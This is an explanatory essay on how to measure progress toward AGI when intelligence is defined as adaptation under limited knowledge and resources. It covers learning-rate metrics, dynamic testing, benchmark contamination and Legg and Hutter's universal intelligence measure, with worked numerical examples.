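# Measuring progress toward AGI when intelligence is defined as adaptation

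## What the definition requires a test to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can handle many kinds of problem, including kinds its makers did not have in mind. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and the definitions in use lead to different measurements. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work" and Google DeepMind's definition to "most cognitive tasks". Under either definition, progress means doing more tasks or doing them better. A separate research tradition defines intelligence as adaptation. Under that definition, a test has to show how a system copes with things it could not already do, and even a long list of accomplishments does not show this.

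### Wang's definition

The best-known definition in this tradition comes from the computer scientist Pei Wang. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as "the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its ..." while working "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus.

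Whether a system's knowledge and resources are sufficient depends on the problems it has to solve. A system has sufficient knowledge of a problem when it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A program that sorts a list of names has both. Wang's Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) is that an intelligent system has neither for the full range of problems it faces. It may be able to solve some of them perfectly with what it has, but those problems don't require intelligence. AIKR consists of three conditions.

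The system is finite, so it can store only so much and work only so fast, and it has to manage those limits itself. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, gives an everyday example of a computer that doesn't manage its own limits. When someone tries to save a file to a full disk, the person has to decide what to delete.

The system is open, meaning that its tasks can have any content as long as they arrive in a form it can take in, such as a language it can process. A hotel receptionist, for example, may have to help a guest who has lost a passport or who insists that the booking records are wrong, and cannot refuse because the request is outside the specification. Most software can reject a task beyond its abilities or information that conflicts with what it already holds.

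The system works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and an answer loses value as time passes. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road has to brake before working out whether a child is running after it. By contrast, an ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds has no answer after two, and waiting longer than three doesn't improve the answer.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they think a definition should not include limits on resources. They argue that if someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent because they had computing power to spare. Wang replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that systems with limited resources differ in kind from systems with unlimited resources, and that a limited system does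 not necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. The dispute matters less for testing, because every system anyone can test is finite. Testers still have to decide whether a system's score should depend on the resources it used.

### Adaptation and skill

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a system draws on its past experience to predict new situations and to spread its limited resources over unlimited demands. This must happen within a single system's lifetime, so the evolution of a species does not qualify. The word is still rather loose, since sand also "adapts" to the bucket someone pours it into, as Thórisson (2020) notes in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*. Thórisson reads Wang's definition as being about handling novelty autonomously, and would add that the system must be able to adapt under constraints that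 it or someone else chooses freely, such as doing the dishes without breaking them or before noon. A tester can easily accept this addition, because any test sets its goals and limits from outside.

A harder problem for measurement is that Wang counts the attempt and not the result, while a test can score only results. By his definition, a system that changes its behaviour sensibly in response to past experience has adapted, even if the world then changes and the new behaviour turns out worse than the old. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, which would bring it closer to the way people speak of clever animals and human experts. Anyone who builds a scored test has in effect accepted a larger role for success.

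Bowen Xu, also at Temple, offers a close variant. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) defines an AGI system as a computer that adapts to an open environment with limited computational resources and satisfies "certain principles". "Limited" is weaker than "insufficient". Every computer has limited resources, so Xu can grant that ordinary machine learning is intelligent in a modest sense. Intelligence is general when the system can adapt to an open environment, where the future may not match the past and the range of problems isn't fixed in advance. Limited resources are bound to fall short there, so Xu regards the two definitions as almost equivalent. Xu leaves disputed points, such as whether an intelligent system has to work in real time, to the unspecified principles.

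Xu also gives an observable sign of adaptation, which is that the system's performance by some measure tends to improve when the environment is relatively stable. Similarly, Wang considers intelligence worth having only in environments that change with some pattern. If an environment never changes, a fixed procedure is simpler and more efficient, and if it changes without any pattern, nothing works. A fair test therefore needs regularities that the system does not yet know but could discover. Improvement on such a test is evidence of adaptation, but a failure to improve is harder to interpret because the system may have adapted sensibly and been unlucky.

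Skill, unlike intelligence, is how well a system performs a given task at a given moment. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", and such an ability may be very high. A conventional chess program can play at master level even though it treats the same position the same way every time and can do nothing else. *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls such systems instinctive. Wang does not mean this as a criticism, since an instinctive system will often outperform an intelligent one at the job it was designed for.

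Skill is a fair guide to intelligence in people. They start with roughly similar inborn abilities, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. Computers don't start with similar abilities, and Wang notes that developers can design or train a system to do well on an IQ test even though it can do and learn nothing else. A high score on a known test is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in a machine, because the score doesn't separate what the system worked out from abilities it already had.

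### Five kinds of definition and their tests

Adaptation is one of several ways to define intelligence, and people who define it differently have reason to want a different test. Wang sorts the definitions by describing a system, human or computer, as three sequences over time: its percepts *P* (what it takes in), its internal states *S* and its actions *A*. Each definition specifies in which respect a computer should resemble a person. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) matches each kind of definition with the evaluation it suggests.

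| Definition by | What should resemble the human case | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | *P*, *S* and *A* together | Compare the system with the human brain |
| Behaviour | *P* and *A*, whatever the internal states | Turing's test: can a judge tell the system from a person in conversation? |
| Capability | The answers to particular problems | Set hard problems, such as the game of Go or a standard set of data |
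| Function | The way a single problem leads to an answer, for each mental function | Go through a list of functions, such as reasoning, planning and learning |
| Principle | The way the whole history of *P* leads to the whole history of *A* | Check whether the system follows a general principle of rationality, whatever the task |

Wang's own definition is of the last kind, and its principle is adaptation under AIKR. Under this definition, a robot with senses and a history unlike any person's should not behave like a person. It might be clever enough to pass Turing's test by pretending to be one, but it could also fail the test and still be highly intelligent. Even a perfect model of the brain would not guarantee human behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the body and on experience.

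Defining intelligence as adaptation conflicts most sharply with defining it by capability, which most public claims about AI rely on. Anyone who uses a capability definition has to specify which problems require intelligence. A common answer is those that only the human mind can solve, but then a problem stops counting as soon as a program solves it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the related complaint that evaluators need an ever-growing set of tasks if performance is the criterion, whereas a definition based on learning or adapting provides its own measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks.

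In practice, all of these schools except probably the structural one give systems tasks and count successes. The same result can therefore serve as evidence for several schools but mean something different to each. Someone who defines intelligence by capability can treat an excellent mathematics score as direct evidence of intelligence. Wang would also need to know how the system came to achieve it, which the score does not show.

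### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Many of the systems that developers now test on benchmarks are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers normally freeze the weights, meaning they stop adjusting them, before they test or release the model, so conversations with users don't change them.

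Defining intelligence as adaptation seems to disqualify a model whose weights are fixed after training. Xu writes that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence in the training stage and none in the test stage, because by then they have stopped learning. This is clearly true of a program that sorts photographs and treats the thousandth as it treated the first, but it is less clear for a language model, which can learn in context. Given a page of rules for an invented language and a few translated sentences, a model may go on to translate new ones. Its weights stay the same, and it loses the new ability once that material is no longer in its context, the input it is currently processing.

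Whether anything the model learns lasts beyond a task depends on the harness, the software around the model. The harness passes the model its inputs, carries out its chosen actions and controls what information is kept. One harness may erase everything after each task, while another may let the model write notes to a file and include them in its input the next day. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Wang's definition covers any information-processing system and does not specify which part has to change, so a file of notes could in principle serve as well as new weights, but testing is needed to find out whether it does.

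### Six requirements

The definition, with its three conditions, leads to six requirements for a test.

1. The tasks are unfamiliar. This follows from openness, and it applies to the developers as much as to the system. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, hold that an AGI system should solve problems that neither it nor its developers know. Developers who know a problem can build their own solution into the program, and the program then gets the credit for their work. Unfamiliar cannot mean unlike everything the system has met, however, or its past experience would be of no use.

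2. The system gets few examples. If it may study thousands of solved cases first, its knowledge is no longer insufficient in any interesting sense. Xu and Ren would give a higher score to a system that needs fewer observations to solve a problem. The requirement is a demanding one: *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists learning from limited data among the open problems on the way to AGI, and puts the experience that current systems need for most tasks at several orders of magnitude more than a person's.

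3. The score reflects improvement. A static test scores performance once, and so measures skill. A dynamic test scores how performance changes with experience during the test, which is what Wang thinks a test of intelligence has to do. At a minimum the tester needs two measurements with some experience in between.

4. Time and computation are limited. Without a limit, a system could work through every possibility and pick the best, which few people would call an intelligent way to solve a problem. The limit also has to bind. A deadline that no system ever comes near leaves the real-time condition untested. Xu and Ren propose to record the time, memory and computation that each system uses, so that a tester can take them into account when comparing scores.

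5. Experience carries over. What a system learns on one task should help it with later ones, and should not wipe out what it learned before. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* includes this, too, in its list of open problems. A system that returns to its starting state after every task may adapt within each of them, but it has no history to draw on. Since the harness often decides what survives from one task to the next, the tester has to specify what it may keep.

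6. The tasks are not all fixed in advance. A secret list of tasks can be unfamiliar and still be fixed. Developers who try the test repeatedly will learn what sort of thing is on it, and will prepare their systems accordingly. Wang rejects reliance on any fixed set of problems, however carefully someone has chosen it. New tasks have to keep coming, or the environment has to change while the system is at work in it. This has a price, since two systems tested a year apart may then have faced different tasks, and the tester has to show that their scores are comparable.

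## Measuring the rate of learning instead of the level of skill

Wang supposes that testers have a reasonable measure, *S*(*t*), of how well a system solves problems at time *t*. The rate at which this score changes is *S*′(*t*). For example, a student who goes from 40 points to 60 over ten weeks has improved at an average rate of two points a week. In Wang's terms, *S*(*t*) measures skill, while *S*′(*t*) comes closer to what people mean by intelligence, and a tester has to measure the two separately.

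### Four kinds of curve

Wang distinguishes four kinds of system by how *S* changes over time.

A system that merely computes has a flat curve, with *S*(*t*) = *c* for some constant *c* and *S*′(*t*) = 0. It returns to its starting state after every run, so the same input always leads to the same output and uses the same resources. A pocket calculator, for example, is very good at arithmetic but doesn't improve with use.

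Learning, in the usual machine learning sense, produces a curve that rises and then levels off. During training, *S*′(*t*) is positive and shrinks towards zero, while *S*(*t*) settles at a constant. A spam filter that a company trains once and then installs follows this curve.

Adaptation has no such end point. The system's knowledge keeps changing, but its learning mechanism stays roughly the same, so Wang treats *S*′(*t*) as a constant. His example is NARS, the reasoning system he has developed. He allows that a system's intelligence can change during its lifetime, but much less than its skills do.

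In a superintelligence, *S*(*t*) and *S*′(*t*) both increase, so the system's skill grows at an increasing rate. Wang considers this purely theoretical because nobody can specify what such a system would be like, beyond calling it superhuman and incomprehensible. That explains why he has no theory of superintelligence, but it is not evidence that nobody can build such a system.

A single fixed test can show the adaptation curve only for a limited time. If the maximum is 100 points and a system gains five points a month, it reaches the maximum within twenty months, and its curve is then flat like the spam filter's. This is another reason for a tester to keep supplying new tasks. Short tests have a related weakness. A few measurements may be enough to tell a flat curve from a rising one, but not to tell whether the rise will last, because a curve that will soon level off can be almost straight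 at first.

### IQ as a rate

Wang supports his view with the origin of the intelligence quotient. IQ was originally a child's "mental age" divided by the child's actual age. A ten-year-old who solved problems as well as a typical twelve-year-old had a quotient of 1.2, or an IQ of 120. Mental age corresponds to *S*(*t*) and actual age to *t*, so Wang concludes that IQ measures the ability to learn rather than the ability to solve problems. However, the quotient is an average rate since birth, which matches the child's present rate only if the child has learned at a steady pace. Modern IQ tests instead compare people of the same age, which has much the same effect because they have all had equally long to learn.

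The average rate between a starting time *t*₀ and a later time *t* is

(*S*(*t*) − *S*(*t*₀)) / (*t* − *t*₀)

and for people, who start from similar points, a tester can leave out *S*(*t*₀) without much harm. For computers *S*(*t*₀) varies enormously. Suppose a system scores 81 on its fifth attempt at a task. If it scored 81 on its first attempt too, it has learned nothing. If it began at 78, it has gained 0.75 points per attempt, and if it began at 20, about 15. The final score is the same in all three cases, and so is the number of attempts. This is why one high score gives no information about *S*′ unless the tester also knows the starting point.

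### Dynamic testing

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. A child who has never had a calculus lesson will fail a calculus test, even if the child could master the subject in a few days. Hahm, a member of the AGI team at Temple University, gives this example in *Dynamic Testing*, a set of slides summarising a review of the same name by Grigorenko and Sternberg (1998), which Wang cites. The review describes procedures for measuring people's potential to learn as well as what they have already learned. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives instruction or feedback, which would count as a source of error in a static test, and measures how the test-taker responds.

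The idea goes back largely to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who died in 1934. He was interested in the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help, which he called the zone of proximal development. Later psychologists turned this into several kinds of test. Budoff gave children who were doing badly at school an ordinary test, trained them on that kind of problem, and tested them again a day later and a month later. Some scored well from the start. Among the low scorers, some improved a great deal with training and others did not. Hahm regards this split as the method's biggest success, because an ordinary test would have put all the low scorers in one group.

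Another method, graduated prompts, uses hints in place of teaching. The examiner gives more and more specific hints until the child solves the problem, then checks whether the child can use the same idea in a different setting. Children who need fewer hints score higher for learning potential. The weak point is the scoring, because some hints help far more than others and nobody knows whether the difference between two hints and three means the same as the difference between one and two.

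Subtracting the first score from the second can overstate the effect of the teaching, because people often do better on a second attempt just from having seen that kind of problem before. Hahm reports that this accounted for a large part of the improvement in dynamic tests. Psychologists therefore need a comparison group that gets the second attempt without the teaching. Unlike a child, a computer system can serve as its own comparison, because the tester can run it once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before every task.

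In a recent dynamic testing experiment, Büchli, Beckmann and Troche (2026, *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions*) gave 279 Swiss schoolchildren puzzles in which they had to work out the missing figure in a grid. One group worked without feedback. The other two got increasingly detailed help after repeated mistakes, one from a tablet and the other from a trained instructor sitting beside the child. Two weeks later, all the children took the same test without help. The tablet group scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than the group without feedback, and the instructor group scored 0.84 higher.

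How much the children appeared to learn depended heavily on how they received help. The instructor's advantage may come partly from working with children one to one, while the other children worked in small groups. Either way, a learning score depends on both the learner and the teaching, much as a benchmark score depends on both a model and its harness.

Büchli and colleagues also expected the learning tests to be more closely related to school grades than the ordinary test was, but they were not. An exploratory analysis suggested that the tablet version did better than the ordinary test among children whose grades were not near the top. Hahm likewise reports that the older dynamic tests predicted school achievement no better than static ones. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) give one reason in *Dynamic assessment*, using an imaginary pupil called Olivia who does badly on standard tests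 but shows a lot of untapped potential on a dynamic one. Her ability to learn doesn't help her if nobody teaches her, so unless something changes at her school, she will probably keep doing badly and the forecast based on her potential will turn out wrong.

This record is discouraging, but it may not apply to machines. Static tests already work fairly well for people, which leaves little for a dynamic test to add. Machines start from very different points, so the two kinds of test should disagree more often. There is some evidence that the two disagree. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, the highest-scoring model was not the one that improved most, although strong models generally improved more than weak ones.

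### Four things to measure

A single rate is not enough to describe how a system learns. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues criticized most tests of intelligent systems for measuring performance at a single point in time and ignoring the process of adaptation. They listed several things that a test of an adaptive system should include, four of which have parallels in learning a language.

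| Quantity | What the tester compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scores on a task after different amounts of training | How many weeks of lessons does it take to pass a Spanish exam? |
| Retention | Scores on a task soon after training and much later | How much Spanish is left after a year without practice? |
| Transfer | Scores on a new task with and without earlier training on another | Does knowing Spanish make Italian quicker to learn? |
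| Interference | Scores on an old task before and after training on a new one | Does learning Italian make someone's Spanish worse? |

A tester can measure transfer in more than one way, and the results can differ. One way is to add a Spanish course to a full Italian course and see whether the student's Italian improves. Another is to keep the total time fixed and compare splitting it between Spanish and Italian with spending it all on Italian. Spanish might help in the first comparison but not in the second, because it improves the student's Italian less than the same time spent on Italian would. Transfer can also be negative, if what the student learned earlier interferes with later learning.

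Interference matters especially for AI because many machine-learning systems lose the ability to do old tasks when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If a system learns ten tasks quickly but forgets the first nine, a tester who measures only how fast it learns the current task will miss the loss.

Bieger and colleagues also point out that what a system already knows partly determines how fast it learns. Someone who recognises letters has an easier time learning to read. This weakens Wang's claim that *S*′ depends mainly on a system's general abilities while *S* depends heavily on its knowledge of the particular problem. Wang says only that *S*′ is less tied to the problem, which seems right. But measuring a rate instead of a level reduces the influence of prior knowledge without removing it. A system that learns a new card game in two rounds may owe its speed to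 the thousand card games in its training data.

### Three formulas and two invented systems

Two recent benchmarks express these ideas as formulas. Both run a system through a series of tasks or attempts, called episodes here, and score each one.

Li and colleagues use two measures. Learning gain is the average score over the last few episodes minus the average over the first few. Each average covers *k* = min(3, *T*/2) episodes, rounded down, where *T* is the total number of episodes, so with five episodes each covers two. Averaging reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky episode. Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores, in points per episode.

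Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compare two runs of the same system. In a stateful run, the system keeps what it gathered on earlier tasks. In a stateless run, it starts afresh each time. Normalised gain is the improvement due to the retained experience, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

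The denominator is the difference between a perfect score and the system's score without experience. The idea comes from education, where Richard Hake used a similar measure in a 1998 survey of six thousand physics students.

Two invented systems show how the formulas work. Over five episodes, each scored out of 100, system A scores 78, 80, 80, 81 and 81, and system B scores 20, 32, 44, 52 and 60. In stateless runs on the same episodes, A averages 78 and B averages 20.

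| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning gain | 81 − 79 = 2 | 56 − 26 = 30 |
| Learning slope | 0.7 | 10 |
| Normalised gain | (80 − 78) / (100 − 78) ≈ 9% | (41.6 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 27% |

The slope equals a weighted sum of the five scores divided by 10. The weights are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which are the episode numbers minus their average, and 10 is the sum of the squares of those weights. For B, the slope is (−40 − 32 + 0 + 52 + 120) / 10 = 10.

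A static test at the end would put A ahead, 81 to 60. All three measures of learning put B ahead, but by different margins. B's learning gain is fifteen times A's, while its normalised gain is only three times A's, because A had 22 points left to gain.

The measures can disagree more seriously than this. If the later episodes were easier, B might also score 20, 32, 44, 52 and 60 without any memory. Its learning gain would still be 30, but its normalised gain would correctly be zero, because experience contributed nothing. If B's stateless mean were 20 as before but its stateful scores came in reverse order, falling from 60 to 20, the normalised gain would still be 27%, because the formula uses only averages, while the learning gain would be −30. Perhaps early experience helped B and later experience confused it. A tester who reports only one of the two numbers will miss one of these cases.

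Small gains need particular caution. Li and colleagues also ran a version of Claude Opus 5 that couldn't learn across episodes because it kept nothing from one to the next. Its measured learning gain was −5.1 points. A's gain of 2 points is smaller in magnitude, and without repeated runs a tester couldn't tell it from chance.

### Ceilings, weak starts and units

Measuring rates instead of levels solves Wang's problem but creates others, most obviously a ceiling. A system that starts at 98 out of 100 can gain at most two points, however well it learns. Dividing the gain by the headroom helps somewhat, but when the headroom is tiny, small chance differences in score produce large percentages. If the system that started at 98 reaches 99, its normalised gain is 50%, nearly twice B's, for a single point. It is safer to design tasks that avoid the ceiling. Asawa and colleagues accept a task only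 if any system's initial performance would be well below the maximum, which in practice means that the task depends on something no system could have learned beforehand.

A weak start causes the opposite distortion. B may have scored 20 in its first episode because it misunderstood the instructions or gave its answers in the wrong format. Correcting that would raise its score sharply without much learning about the task itself. Hahm notes that some psychologists attribute much of children's poor performance to a similar failure to understand the question. Normalised gain has the same weakness, because anything that lowers the stateless score raises the gain. In one of Asawa and colleagues' tasks, gain appeared mainly because the stateless runs often scored zero. A developer could therefore improve a system's gain by making it perform worse without memory. This would not raise normalised reward,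 the other score Asawa and colleagues report, because that score compares every system with the same fixed reference instead of its own stateless runs.

The hardest problem is that points on a test are not a natural unit, so which of two systems improved more can depend on how the tester records the result. Suppose one system cuts the time it needs for a puzzle from 60 minutes to 30, and another cuts it from 10 minutes to 5. Measured in minutes saved, the first system improved six times as much as the second. Measured in puzzles per hour, the first went from one to two and the second from six to twelve, so the second improved six times as much as the first.

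The same applies to A and B. If going from 20 to 60 takes only careful reading, and going from 78 to 81 takes a real discovery, then A may have learned more than B, whatever the formulas give. Averaging over many tasks adds to the problem, because the tester has to decide how much each task counts. Bieger and colleagues hold that such an average works only if the scores are on a common scale and the tester corrects for each task's complexity and size. Li and colleagues put their games on a common scale and give each of the five hardest games three times the weight of the others, which is reasonable but still their own choice.

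Testers also have to choose whether to calculate the rate *S*′ per episode, per hour or per dollar of computing. A system that thinks for an hour before each move may learn a lot per episode but very little per hour.

Wang accepts that there may be no natural unit, and would rank systems against one another instead of measuring them. Some comparisons of learning do not depend on the unit. If two systems start from the same score on the same task, the one that ends higher has improved more on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Budoff's comparison of low scorers was roughly of this kind, since an ordinary test could not distinguish them before the training. A and B cannot be compared this way because their scores never overlap. For a firmer result, a tester could look for a task on which both begin at about 20.

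### Whether success should count for more

All of this assumes that the rate of learning is the right thing to measure. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin agree with Wang that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a key mark of intelligence, but they describe two kinds of intelligent system that his definition could leave out.

One of Crosby and Shevlin's counterexamples to Wang's definition is the Resilient Expert. A bee finds its way by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days and keeping track of its own speed and direction. With so many methods, it rarely has to navigate with insufficient knowledge or resources. Wang can answer that his assumption applies to a system's situation as a whole and not to every single task. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this and reply that people would still call an imagined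 expert intelligent if it had ample knowledge and resources in every domain.

The other kind is the Fragile Genius, such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but depends entirely on other people for food and clothing. Most of us are fragile in this way, since few people could feed themselves without modern society. Crosby and Shevlin don't think that makes us less intelligent than our neolithic ancestors. They would keep insufficiency as the central idea and give more weight to how complex a system's tasks are and how well it does them.

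Both have a high *S*, but a test of adaptation might find an *S*′ close to zero. Wang gives a possible answer in his 2022 report. He agrees that it makes sense to compare systems on a particular application, but regards this as a comparison of their skill and usefulness. Training can raise a system's skill without any change to its design, so the skill may have little to do with its intelligence. On this view, the bee's navigation and the composer's symphonies still count as skills, and skill is the relevant measure for someone who needs a symphony.

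This works better for the composer than for the bee. The composer lacks breadth, but was not born able to write symphonies and must have learned very fast at some point, so measuring *S*′ during those years would have shown this. The bee inherited much of its ability, and Wang's definition excludes what a species acquires through evolution, so he has to deny that good navigation makes the individual bee intelligent. Whether that is a flaw or just a consequence of the definition depends on how closely a technical term should follow ordinary speech.

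Crosby and Shevlin's argument about the complexity of tasks is harder to reject. A system that quickly learns which of two buttons gives a reward and a system that quickly learns to diagnose engine faults could have identical learning curves, but few people would call them equally intelligent. Even someone who fully accepts Wang's definition therefore has to consider what a system learned as well as how quickly it learned.

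## Choosing tasks the system was not prepared for

A test can show how fast a system learns only if the system hasn't already practised the tasks. The system may have encountered the same or similar tasks in training, or its developers may have prepared it for them. Xu and Ren call the second problem "the trap of developers' experience". Developers can fall into it just by using a problem to debug a program.

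### Five sources of tasks

Testers can get their tasks from five kinds of source, which differ in how much anyone can find out beforehand.

A fixed, published set of questions gives the least protection against preparation. Anyone can tune a system to it, and if a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data may include both the questions and the answers. There are signs of this even for the ARC puzzles, whose designer meant them to be hard to prepare for. A program can also do well without having seen the exact questions. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions a small program from 2003 that did fairly well on many IQ tests, which contain much the same kinds of question every time. To detect preparation, a tester can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the system scores lower on these, it had probably memorised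 some of the old ones.

A hidden fixed set prevents memorisation as long as it stays hidden. Keeping it hidden is difficult when the tester has to run a company's model on the company's own servers, because the company then receives the questions. Scores also leak information. Suppose a developer submits fifty versions of a system to a hidden set of 100 tasks, and each version can solve 60% of such tasks. If the versions succeed and fail independently, luck alone will bring the best score to about 71. Testing the best version on a second, unused hidden set would reveal this, because its score would fall back to about 60. Xu and Ren also point out that developers need to see the problems afterwards to find out what went wrong, or the test does little for research, but the problems are then no longer unknown.

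A tester can generate unlimited tasks from templates. A template might be a question about when two trains will meet, with a program filling in the distance between them and their speeds. But developers who work out the template can generate a million practice problems the same way. A system prepared this way still scores well when only the numbers change, but its score falls when the structure changes, for example when one of the trains stops halfway.

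Worlds with invented rules, such as the games in Li and colleagues' Learn2Play, make most knowledge of the real world useless. A system can still be prepared for them, because people who invent rules borrow from games they know, where keys usually open doors and red usually means danger. A system that picks up every key before it has seen a door is relying on experience from elsewhere. The tester can check for this by reversing the rule, so that keys lock doors. Even an adaptive system may be slower in the reversed game, but it should recover.

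Finally, a tester can use an open set of tasks that nobody lists in advance, such as whatever users ask or problems people write after the system is finished. Xu and Ren cite a general game playing competition as an example of constantly designing new problems. Developers can't prepare for a particular task in such a set, but they can prepare for what people usually want, and most requests resemble earlier ones. To see how much this matters, the tester can check whether scores fall as tasks become less similar to older material.

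The open set protects against preparation better than the other four, and it is the only one that fully meets Wang's condition of openness. But most of these checks rely on a drop in score, and a score can also drop because the new tasks are harder, so the tester needs an independent way to tell how hard they are.

### Counting every task

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, turned it into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

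Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after each action.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
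- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the idea of an environment with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, two or none may be a better guess, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to find out by acting. The rewards it misses in the meantime usually lower its score, so to that extent the measure rewards adaptation.

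The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) sets each environment's weight. Every additional bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Some weighting is unavoidable, because an infinite number of environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but few people would call 58 the intelligent answer. By giving more weight to simple environments, the measure rewards agents that on the whole try simple explanations first.

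Specialized systems score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a high reward in the environment that represents chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which action has brought reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. They also note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it.

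A complex environment can still be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one whose shortest description is extremely long, but which pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weights therefore don't rank environments by difficulty, although people often read them that way.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can compute *K* for every environment, so a tester can only approximate *K*. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Υ as only a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

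### The 2011 prototype

A practical test has to sample environments. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes a test designed for any kind of subject, including people, animals and machines. It would start with very simple environments and adjust their complexity and speed to the subject's performance. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a simplified version without these adjustments to test 20 people from a university department and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps and updates a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation.

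The subject moved around a small network of cells, which human subjects saw as coloured squares on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved around the same cells, both repeating the same fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards and Evil left negative ones. Nobody told the subjects any of this, so they had to discover which symbol stood for Good and, ideally, predict where it would go next. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a subject that moved at random could expect an average of 0.

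Each test had seven exercises, which grew from three cells and 20 steps to nine cells and 80 steps. The 350 steps in total would take a person about 20 minutes. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant overall, and there was no clear pattern of significant differences across the seven sizes. Both did worse as the sequence of moves became more complex, with a stronger correlation for Q-learning (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

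Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took it for granted that Q-learning was less intelligent than a university researcher, so they concluded that something was wrong with the test, not that the two were equally intelligent. This would be circular if they were trying to find out which was more intelligent, but it is a reasonable way to check a new instrument, just as a thermometer that shows the same temperature for ice and boiling water must be faulty.

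The way the researchers ran the experiment was partly at fault. They had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations on randomly generated environments of the same general kind, and a test built from templates allows this sort of preparation. The people had no such practice. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that most of them didn't understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and that many found the coloured squares distracting. A longer test might have given a different result, although it would also have given Q-learning, which learns slowly, more time to improve.

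Insa Cabrera considers the choice of environments a more fundamental problem. In the spirit of Legg and Hutter's weights, the prototype generated the moves of the characters Good and Evil by a rule that made long sequences less likely than short ones. In an exercise with five cells, the sequence averaged only about five moves. The characters never reacted to what the subject did. The process was unlikely to produce situations that required advanced reasoning or cooperation, or in which a lesson from an earlier exercise would help. In environments like these, a person has little opportunity to do anything that a program using a table of expected rewards cannot do.

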